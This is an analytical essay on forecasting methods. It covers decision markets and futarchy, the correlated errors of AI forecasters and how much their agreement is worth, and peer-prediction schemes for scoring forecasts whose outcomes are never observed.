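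One of their two other solutions applies when the decision maker always takes the option that looks best according to the forecast. The forecaster receives the value the decision maker gets from the outcome, plus a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the best option is known to be better than any other by more than 0.05 on average. If the bonus is at most 0.05, the forecaster always loses more than it can gain by steering the decision maker to a worse option. This avoids Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit by assuming a minimum gap between the options, which a decision maker may not know. It still doesn't reward accurate forecasts for options nobody takes.

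The other solution removes the advantage of predictable outcomes. In the expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), the second part depends only on the option's true chance of success, q, so Boeken and colleagues score only an estimate of the first, the squared error of the forecast p. If the decision maker uses the option n times and it succeeds in a share q̂ of them, an unbiased estimate is

(p − q̂)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1).

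Suppose the forecast is 80% and seven of ten comparable projects succeed. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed rate is 0.01, and subtracting 0.023 to correct for sampling noise gives an estimated squared error of −0.013. A true squared error cannot be negative, but the estimates are right on average. An honest forecaster therefore expects an estimate of zero whichever option the decision maker takes. The method needs at least two outcomes for every option used, all under the same forecast. It could work for a company that hires many developers, but not for a single stimulus package.

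### The dispute over governing by markets

Hanson calls the use of decision markets in government "futarchy". Voters would choose the goals, and betting markets would determine which policies to adopt. Critics have long objected that the prices show correlations rather than causal effects. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the general argument in 2015. The best-known recent version is *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight.

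Dynomight imagines a Tesla chair who is thinking of firing Elon Musk and opens markets on the share price if she fires him and if she doesn't. Traders have heard rumours that she wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumours are probably true and she may go on to damage the company. Traders could therefore forecast a lower share price if she fires him than if she doesn't, even if a new chief executive would do a better job.

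Hanson accepts that this can happen. His 2002 slides called it "decision selection bias". As remedies, he suggested letting insiders trade and using prices from just before a clearly announced decision. If those prices already reflect everything the chair knows, her decision gives traders no new information. He also argues that the problem is uncommon, but his later post *Decision Selection Bias* supports this with diagrams of hypothetical cases, not a count of real decisions.

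When market prices determine which option is chosen, they can rank the options wrongly. Dynomight's example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per ticket if it lands heads, and refund tickets on the other coin. If traders expect to learn which way B always lands before the market closes, a ticket on B is worth nearly $1. Either B always lands heads and the ticket pays, or its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. So the price of B rises well above that of A, although A is more likely to land heads.

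A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran this market, and traders pushed B to about 90%. In his version, the organiser revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before closing, so traders had time to correct the price. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the early price was biased, and that a version with a random closing date could stay biased until the end. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and the decision follows. When the decision date is uncertain, he proposes holding a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

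One commenter on Dynomight's post defended the markets differently. Someone can safely overpay for a ticket on an option that will probably lose, because a refund is likely. But if buying the ticket would make that option win, the buyer will have to keep the ticket. The prices of losing options may therefore be far too high while the highest price still identifies the best option. This argument is plausible when traders have no more to learn, but it doesn't justify trusting the early prices in the coin market.

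*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that bias can remain even if the prices determine the choice and no outside news arrives. In its example, a market decides whether to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Each trader has private information about the economy. If traders believe that the market approves monuments only when most of them are optimistic about the economy, they will treat approval as a sign of a strong economy. They will therefore pay more for tickets conditional on approval, and the market may approve a statue that everyone knows is a waste of money. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often traders would settle on that belief.

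Both sides agree that random decisions can help, but disagree about how many are needed. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise accept. If the market accepts half of all proposals, only about one rejection in 21 would be random, so forecasts conditional on rejection would still mostly reflect the market's reasons for rejecting them. Counting only bets on the random rejections would avoid this. Hanson acknowledges that forecasts conditional on acceptance could remain biased.

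Manipulation can also be cheap when bets count in only a small random sample of cases. In another example from the bronze bull essay, a coin flip decides 1% of cases, and bets count only in those. In the other 99%, officials follow the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor could risk up to about 158 times the value of a government contract to keep its own price high and break even on average. Dividing each payment by its small probability would restore the expected loss from manipulation, but traders would need far more money to cover their possible losses.

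The practical evidence does little to settle the dispute. Ford ran internal markets on whether new car features would interest customers, conditional on testing them. Features that traded at lower prices turned out to be overpriced. Traders may have assumed that Ford would test a feature only if it had some hidden merit, but Ford may also have cancelled some of those bets instead of settling them at zero. On Manifold, traders using conditional markets beat a user at rock-paper-scissors by four rounds to three, but they would have had an even chance of winning by guessing.

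Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, and suggests treating their prices like observational statistics. That seems right for markets that only advise decision-makers. Their prices can contain useful information, but a gap between two conditional prices needs the same scrutiny as a difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients in an observational study.

### FutureSearch's causal forecasts

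FutureSearch claims that its AI forecaster can give causal answers without random decisions if four assumptions hold: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the relevant context, the decision will be made soon, and it is hard to reverse. For a funder choosing between grants of $0, $100 and $1,000, for example, the company would also instruct the forecaster to imagine advising the funder in person, treat each amount as a separate hypothetical, and include other people's reactions, since a public grant might attract other donors.

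These assumptions remove some sources of confusion. If the funder is about to decide and has shared the application, the forecaster has less reason to wonder what events led to the grant. But a single person can still act on private information, as in the Tesla example, and the forecaster has to trust the funder that the context is complete. The problem also remains in the company's own example of a pause on AI training, because Congress decides, not a single person.

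FutureSearch says its approach is based on practice rather than theory and appears to work as well as advice from a great human forecaster. It bases this on the reasoning it has observed, which may not reflect what determined the answers. It also cites its forecaster's track record, but good ordinary forecasts don't show that the estimated effects of grants are right, and the post reports no test against a randomised experiment. A funder could run such a test by recording the predicted effect of each borderline application, choosing among them by lottery, and comparing the average prediction with the difference in average outcomes between winners and losers.

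## How much agreement among forecasters is worth

A user who can't wait for the outcome can ask several forecasters the same question. If three AI models from different companies each give a 30% chance of a recession by the end of 2028, the figure seems more reliable than if only one had given it. The argument for trusting it more has three premises: each forecaster does better than chance, their errors are independent, and none copied its answer.

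Suppose three forecasters answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so when they agree they are right 93% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question but are still right only 70% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, their unanimous answers are even less accurate, at 23%. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 extends the first case to larger groups. If voters are independent and each is better than chance, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

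Copying also makes errors dependent, but it deserves a premise of its own because an auditor can sometimes find it in a forecaster's logs.

### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose the errors of n forecasters all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

The average of m independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters, by the same formula as for a group of linked questions:

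m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

| Error correlation r | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last column is 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand forecasters are worth no more than two independent ones.

Votes on yes-or-no questions have a similar limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) derive it in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* by assuming that part of a question's difficulty is shared by all the models. Each question has an ease score U that all the models share, and each model has a separate random score ξ, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. A model errs if √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξ falls below a threshold, where ρ sets how much the shared score matters. For models that are right 80% of the time, the threshold is −0.84. With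 unlimited models, the vote is wrong whenever more than half of them err, which happens when U < −0.84/√ρ. If ρ is 0.5, this happens on 12% of questions, and no way of combining the answers can do better.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a preprint, measured error correlation for three older models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave probabilities for 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, without searching the web. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula, the three models count as 1.2 forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 1.3. (The preprint gives 1.3 for the three models, but that is the figure for an unlimited number.)

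Some of these outcomes were probably in the models' training data. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78.

### Shared bias and shared luck

Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two perfect forecasters of fair coin tosses would both say 50% every time, so both would have an error of −0.5 after heads and +0.5 after tails. Their errors would have a correlation of 1, although neither had made a mistake. The formula correctly implies that averaging their forecasts won't improve the score, but you can't tell from the correlation whether they share a bias.

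To separate the two, write each forecast as q + b, where q is the chance of the event given the available evidence and b is the forecaster's mistake. The error is then b + (q − Y), where Y is the outcome. The second part is luck, and it is the same for every forecaster. Let U now stand for the average of q(1 − q), which is the variance of the luck. If the forecasters' mistakes have variance V and covariance C, and are unrelated to the luck, the error correlation is

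r = (C + U)/(V + U).

Even if the mistakes are independent, so that C is zero, r is positive whenever the questions are uncertain.

Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for luck. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.162, so a correlation of 0.77 implies a covariance of about 0.125. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If that score was all luck, subtracting it from both the variance and the covariance leaves a correlation of about 0.53 between the models' mistakes, and the three models count as about 1.5 independent forecasters. The community presumably made some mistakes of its own, which would make the luck smaller and the corrected correlation higher. But it may also have had newer information than the models, in which case more of the models' error was luck. If luck accounted for 0.125 of the variance, the models' mistakes would be uncorrelated.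 The correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't establish how much bias the models share.

Better evidence would come from questions whose true probabilities a researcher can calculate, like Potash's puzzles about newspapers and batteries. The researcher could then correlate how far each model's forecasts were from those probabilities. On real questions, luck averages out over many outcomes, so a forecaster that is persistently too high is probably biased. All three of Spiro's models forecast too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is good evidence of a shared bias. The correlation of 0.77 doesn't reflect this bias, because an error that is the same on every question doesn't change a correlation.

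Spiro contrasts the correlation of 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from an earlier publication that used different questions. The two are hard to compare because the correlation depends on how uncertain the questions are. If luck contributed 0.084 to the error variance here, people with independent mistakes would need a total error variance of 0.28 to have a correlation as low as 0.3, which is worse than they would do by always saying 50%. A fair comparison would require correlating the errors of individual people on these 568 questions.

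*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared models and people on the same items, though these were language puzzles, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven developers had an effective number of 2.2 to 2.5 votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for people. But the study treated whatever answer most of 100 people had chosen as correct. Mistakes that most people share therefore didn't count as errors, which makes human errors look more independent than they are.

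### Wrong in the same way

Shared mistakes are easier to see on questions with known answers, where luck about the future plays no part. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests to measure how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

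More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, and that two models one standard deviation above average do so on about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points, so choosing models from different companies does little to make their errors independent.

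However, random choice is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and two people who had never met would often choose the same one. Sometimes the answer marked wrong is also correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on a test of over 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 of them chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Accurate models make fewer ordinary errors, so faulty and misleading questions probably account for a larger share of their answers marked wrong, which would explain part of their higher agreement.

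Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two chatbot answers was better and compared their choices with reference labels. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time on the same 400 pairs, with a correlation of 0.20. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among the leading models, but the study measured difficulty by the small models' performance, which may not reflect what is hard for a model like Claude Opus 5.

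In Kohli's main dataset, a typical model was right about 68% of the time, and when all nine models gave the same answer, that answer was right 90.9% of the time. The agreement of the other eight therefore multiplied the odds that a model's answer was correct by about 5. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have multiplied the odds by more than 400. A likelihood ratio of 5 is still useful, and better than many checks on forecasts provide, but agreement from just two independent models of typical accuracy would provide roughly the same.

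A majority vote can also do worse than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the average model scored only 74.6%, so a lawyer who didn't know which model was best would have gained almost 10 percentage points from the vote. The paper's conclusion that majority voting does not help is therefore too strong.

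They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random among the four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Gains from mixing models

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models' errors were independent, the best team of a given size would be the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be the better addition.

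Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested this on 113 Metaculus questions that resolved between May and July 2025. They had three forecasts per question from each of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast. They then scored all 101 combinations of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two from the model they had trained and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

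Removing Grok and choosing the best remaining team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Grok ranked third in accuracy by itself, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. These differences in score are small, and Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also chose the best of 101 teams on the same questions they used to score it, so its advantage would probably shrink on new questions.

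A more diverse group of forecasters isn't always more accurate. The effective number measures how much independent information a group has relative to its size, and a group of poor forecasters can have a high one. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A group of just GPT, Claude and Grok got 93.3% with an effective number of 1.4. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group did beat them.

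Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models on 94 questions from the prediction site Manifold, all of which resolved after every model's training cutoff. The models could not search the web. The unweighted average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, so the first premise of the argument from agreement did not hold for this crowd. Douven then fitted a logistic regression to 160 earlier questions to weight each model. With those weights, the score on the 94 questions improved to 0.241.

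Douven attributes the gain to models with unusual errors. Across the 15 models, the size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were, and almost none with its accuracy. The first correlation is suggestive, but with only 15 models it is not quite significant at the 5% level. A simpler explanation for most of the gain is that the learned weights may mainly have corrected overconfidence. Forecasting 50% every time, without using the models, would have achieved 0.063 of the 0.072 improvement. A formula using only two of the models scored 0.243, nearly as good as the regression, and it can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%.

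Plain averaging looked better in an earlier experiment. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and co-authors took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions in a live tournament, and could not distinguish its accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. With 31 questions, only a large difference would have been detectable. Douven also points out that those people each made a single forecast, while traders on Manifold keep revising theirs. On a larger set of questions, Manifold's prices at the date of the latest training cutoff had half the Brier score of the 15-model average. Combining forecasts worked well for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, but its groups had built their models separately.

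### Where dependence comes from

Different developers train their models on much of the same public text. If most articles about a technology are too optimistic, every model trained on them may be too. Spiro looked for signs of this by comparing the average errors of models and people in five subject areas. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, both overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 percentage points, and their errors followed a similar pattern across the five areas (a correlation of 0.87). The models can't have influenced those human forecasts, so they may have learned people's biases from their writing. However, only 16 of the questions were about technology, and five areas are too few to establish a pattern. If models do learn biases this way, agreement between an AI and a human expert is also weaker evidence than it seems.

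Forecasters that search the web can read the same pages. Suppose five models each give a 70% chance that a company will go bankrupt, and all rely on the same newspaper report. If the report is false, all five forecasts are wrong, however different the models are. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving forecasters separate pieces of evidence avoided herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. They recommend reporting how far the forecasters' evidence overlaps, as well as which models they use. An auditor with saved copies of the pages can measure the overlap.

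A forecaster can also copy other forecasts. Paleka and colleagues note that people had been betting on Manifold since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. A model could take the market price from its training text or from a search. It is then circular to compare the model's accuracy with the crowd's or to treat their agreement as confirmation. If three models all repeat a market's 30%, the user still has only the traders' forecast.

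Human forecasters look at market prices too, so it would be unrealistic to keep prices from an AI forecaster. Paleka and colleagues propose giving the AI the price and measuring how much its forecast improves on it. Agreement between models can also be compared with the price. If two models both forecast 30% when the market price implies 30%, they may have added nothing. If both forecast 45%, they at least agree on something the price doesn't reflect, although they may have got it from the same article.

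People could also copy chatbots' forecasts. Spiro tested this with 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Community forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but no more than we would expect from forecasts that were becoming more accurate. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Paying forecasters for agreeing with one another would give them another reason to copy.

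### What disagreement shows

Disagreement puts a minimum on error. If the true chance of an event is q, and forecasters give probabilities pᵢ with an average of p̄, then

average of (pᵢ − q)² = (p̄ − q)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

Aitchison and colleagues use this identity with the outcome in place of q. The last term is the spread of the forecasts, which anyone can calculate immediately. If three forecasters give a recession 10%, 30% and 50%, the spread is 0.027, so their typical miss (the root mean square) is at least 16 percentage points, whatever the true chance is. If all three say 30%, the minimum is zero, but they could still all be wrong by 60 points.

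The identity also shows that the average forecast's Brier score is never worse than the individual forecasters' average score. But adding more varied forecasters doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate. Douven notes that the spread and the average individual error can't change independently, since a new member with absurd forecasts increases both.

Two forecasters can disagree even though both forecasts are reasonable given what each forecaster knew. One may have read this morning's employment figures while the other has not. The user then has a reason to investigate that they would not have had if the forecasters had agreed. Disagreement can also improve the forecasts. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which discussing a question made groups of different models more accurate, but not groups of copies of one model.

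Disagreement also shows where another opinion could matter. In a majority vote, replacing one voter can change the result only if it was decided by a single vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested replacing one of seven AI judges with a separate verification procedure. The replacement strongly affected the 16% of cases that were this close and made no difference to the rest, so a limited budget is better spent on the close cases. However, checking only those cases would miss any errors in unanimous answers, and in Kohli's main dataset 29 of the 319 unanimous answers were wrong.

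## Scoring forecasters against one another

Agreement is weaker evidence when forecasters have a reason to agree. Some schemes still pay forecasters for agreeing, because the outcome can't be used to score them. For example, nobody will ever observe how many deaths a policy prevented, and a forecaster who can collect payment only if a company survives has an incentive to call its bankruptcy impossible. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes that reward people by comparing their reports with other people's.

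### Paying for matching answers

Suppose a government asks experts which of its past policies saved lives. One policy in ten did. Each expert studies the evidence separately and judges a policy correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays an expert $1 for giving the same answer as another expert picked at random. If two honest experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. But if both say "no" about every policy without reading anything, they always match and earn the dollar.

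Even an expert who expects the others to be honest has a reason to hide unusual evidence. Effective policies are rare, so evidence for "yes" raises the chance that a policy worked only to 31%, and the chance that another expert says "yes" only to 38%. The expert therefore earns an average of 62 cents by saying "no" and 38 cents by saying "yes". Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used output agreement, which rewards matching answers, in a 2004 image-labelling game. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx" than by typing "Iberian lynx".

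### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller and co-authors proposed in 2005, fixes the problem of unusual evidence. The organiser converts each expert's answer into a probability that another expert will say "yes", and scores that probability with a proper scoring rule. In the example, "yes" counts as a forecast of 38% and "no" as a forecast of 22%. If the others are honest, an expert with evidence for "yes" expects a Brier score of 0.237 for answering "yes" and 0.265, which is worse, for answering "no". The organiser needs to know the base rate and how the experts interpret their evidence to convert the answers, which is rarely realistic.

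Honesty is an equilibrium here, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. Everyone saying "no" every time is also an equilibrium, and it gives better scores. Each "no" then counts as a 22% forecast of "yes", and because nobody ever says "yes", it scores 0.047, while honest experts average 0.187 (lower is better).

Real people find such equilibria. In 2014 Gao and co-authors had online workers play a simple peer prediction game, and the workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones. Workers paid a fixed fee reported more honestly. The test favoured the fixed fee, because honest answers took no effort and the workers had many rounds to learn to coordinate.

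Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the need to know the base rate. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. People are rewarded for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In the example, experts with evidence for "yes" predict that 38% of the others will say "yes", and the rest predict 22%. If the policy worked, about 80% say "yes", compared with an average prediction of 35%, so the correct answer, "yes", is more common than predicted. If the policy didn't work, about 20% say "yes", compared with an average prediction of 25%, so the correct answer is again more common than predicted, but this time it is "no".

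This requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs, and there are still dishonest equilibria whose rewards are at least as high. The evidence that it works is also weaker than it looks, because most experiments told people that honesty would maximise their reward without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it makes answers more honest, but it would presumably do so with any formula, or none. In one exception, Ray Weaver and Prelec (2013), people were only shown their scores after each question, and they gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names.

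### A peer's answer as a noisy outcome

Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that a policy saved lives. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.49 if the policy worked and 0.09 if it didn't, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the outcome. If we use another expert's yes-or-no answer in place of the outcome, and that expert is wrong 20% of the time, the average scores become 0.41 and 0.17. The first expert would also expect a better score by reporting 38%, the chance that the other expert says "yes", than by reporting the 30% they believe.

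Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct for the peer's errors. Let e₁ be the rate at which peers say "no" when the truth is "yes", and e₀ the rate at which they say "yes" when the truth is "no". Let S(1) and S(0) be the forecast's Brier scores for the two possible truths. The surrogate score is

[(1 − e₀)S(1) − e₁S(0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer says "yes", and

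[(1 − e₁)S(0) − e₀S(1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer says "no".

With both error rates at 0.2, these come to 0.623 and −0.043. If the policy worked, the peer says "yes" 80% of the time, and the expected score is

0.8 × 0.623 + 0.2 × (−0.043) = 0.49.

If it didn't, the expected score is

0.2 × 0.623 + 0.8 × (−0.043) = 0.09.

Both match the true Brier scores, so forecasters again do best by reporting honestly. But these scores are noisier, with the two possible values 0.67 apart, compared with 0.40 for the true scores. If peers were right only 55% of the time, the gap would be 4.0, and the organiser would need a great many questions to average out the noise.

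The organiser can estimate the error rates without seeing any outcomes, from how often peers agree. In the example, one expert says "yes" to 26% of the policies, two experts both do so for 10%, and three all do so for 5.84%. Let a be the chance of a "yes" when the policy worked, so that a = 1 − e₁. Liu and Chen's equations then give

a + e₀ = (0.0584 − 0.10 × 0.26) / (0.10 − 0.26²) = 1.

Since one policy in ten worked, 0.1a + 0.9e₀ must equal 0.26. The solution is a = 0.8 and e₀ = 0.2, which is correct.

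If everyone always says "no", the answers carry no information and the method pays nothing. The organiser needs to know only whether most of the true answers are "yes" or "no", not the exact base rate. Without that, the organiser couldn't tell honest experts from experts who reversed every answer. Liu and Chen prove that, with enough questions and experts, an expert does best by answering honestly whatever the others do, provided the others' answers contain some information. The proof assumes that the questions are similar, that each expert treats them all in the same way, and that experts' errors are independent given the true answer.

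### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that scores forecasters against a better-informed peer. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see every earlier forecast. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 5%. The last forecast stands in for the outcome because its author had the most information.

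Each forecaster earns the improvement over the previous forecast, on a logarithmic score. If someone moves the market from 30% to 40% and the last forecast is 60%, the payment is

0.6 × ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.6/0.7) ≈ 0.11.

If the last forecast is 20%, they lose about 0.07. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because the final one knows little that they don't, but nobody can tell in advance who those few will be. If everyone repeats the starting forecast, nobody improves on it, so nobody earns anything.

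Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent given the truth. They note that ordinary prediction markets need almost the same assumptions. However, an ordinary market that doesn't meet them still pays out according to the actual outcome, so forecasters who share a mistake lose by it.

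### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a method in which the organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into separate groups, and pays each person for coming close to another group's median forecast. The idea is that the best way to predict what good forecasters will say is to work out the answer.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with one another can agree without doing careful work. For example, three people might forecast how many will die in pandemics over the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, because nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues argue that the two low-effort equilibria disappear if everyone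 knows that at least one person will do the serious work.

They also give a model in which a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, θ, with weight α, and close to the others' average forecast, f̄, with weight π. The best forecast is then

f = (αE[θ] + πE[f̄]) / (α + π).

If everyone's evidence is unbiased and the others are honest, both expectations equal the forecaster's own estimate, so the forecaster reports it. This holds only if α is above zero. If forecasters cared only about the prize, they could all add 10,000 deaths to their honest estimates, and nobody would gain by stopping.

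Private information is a harder problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the score depends on that team's median, so anyone who finds the article must also persuade teammates in order to shift it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams that share information freely.

They tested the method in June 2021 on questions about things like COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney, all of which would resolve at the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. The first group competed on accuracy, the second competed on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third had its prizes awarded at random. The table gives the median error in standard deviations,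 relative to the average in the random-prize group, so lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat no scoring. On best guesses, it did as well as scoring against outcomes, but the margin of error on that comparison was roughly 0.14, which is large relative to the 0.19 total benefit of scoring. Across the full range of percentiles, it did slightly but significantly worse than scoring against outcomes.

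This tested accuracy, but it was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring. Lehmann objects that the participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel they probably trusted more than themselves, rather than those of another group like their own. The superforecasters were also competing to predict real outcomes, which gave both groups a reason to aim for the truth. Neither group would have that reason on a question that never resolves.

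In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks in summer 2020 predicting US COVID-19 deaths, first as things stood and then if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies. Asking about immediate adoption means that forecasters don't have to guess what would lead a government to act, and that questions about policies it never adopts don't have to be voided. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 in 2020.

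The second study measures agreement between teams that read much of the same research and had a financial incentive to agree. It doesn't test accuracy, because nobody observed what those policies would have done. Later research fits some of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But it found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters rated the best single policy. The later studies examined somewhat different policies. In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

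The forecasts without new policies could be checked against the outcome. Their median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000, an error more than twice the largest policy effect. This error may cancel out when we subtract one forecast from another, but it shows that two teams can agree closely on the policies while the forecasters as a whole are far off on the epidemic. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using the method for much longer-range questions, where even this partial check would be unavailable.

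### Whether peer scores find better forecasters

A stronger test is to calculate peer scores before the outcomes are known and check afterwards who was right. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) ran this test retrospectively on 14 sets of human forecasts, seven of them from large forecasting tournaments. They ranked the forecasters by each of five peer scores, including the surrogate score.

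More accurate forecasters tended to do better on each of the five scores. Of the forecasters who ranked in the top 30% on all five, about 60% were also in the top 30% by their true Brier score, twice the rate from picking at random. Ranking that high on all five therefore multiplies the odds that a forecaster is truly in the top 30% by about 3.5.

Wang and colleagues then averaged the forecasts of only the top-ranked people, usually the top tenth. Over the 14 datasets, this improved the Brier score from 0.145 for the average of everyone to between 0.111 and 0.115, depending on the peer score used. But on one dataset, where the majority was right on 62% of questions, selecting people by any of the five peer scores worsened the Brier score from 0.237 to above 0.26. The majority's low accuracy doesn't by itself explain this failure, because four of the five peer scores improved the result on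 another dataset, where the majority was right on only 58% of questions.

These results are good evidence that peer scores can measure accuracy when forecasters aren't trying to earn high ones. The tournament forecasters were competing to be right about real events, so they had no reason to coordinate. The results are much weaker evidence about what would happen if forecasters were rewarded for their peer scores. Lehmann finds the evidence on that too sparse and weak to recommend any of these schemes for practical use yet.

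### When the forecasters are language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. One experiment compared three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using a smaller model, Mistral-7B, as the only expert. Across 85 subject areas, the larger models got higher average scores, and higher scores went with greater accuracy. Training on the peer prediction reward seemed to change ordinary Llama models little, so the paper suggests that the scores may work on models without this training.

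This is encouraging, but telling an 8-billion-parameter model from a model fifty times its size is an easy test. The paper also uses size as a stand-in for the quality of a model's reasoning, and the experiment didn't involve forecasts of events that had yet to happen.

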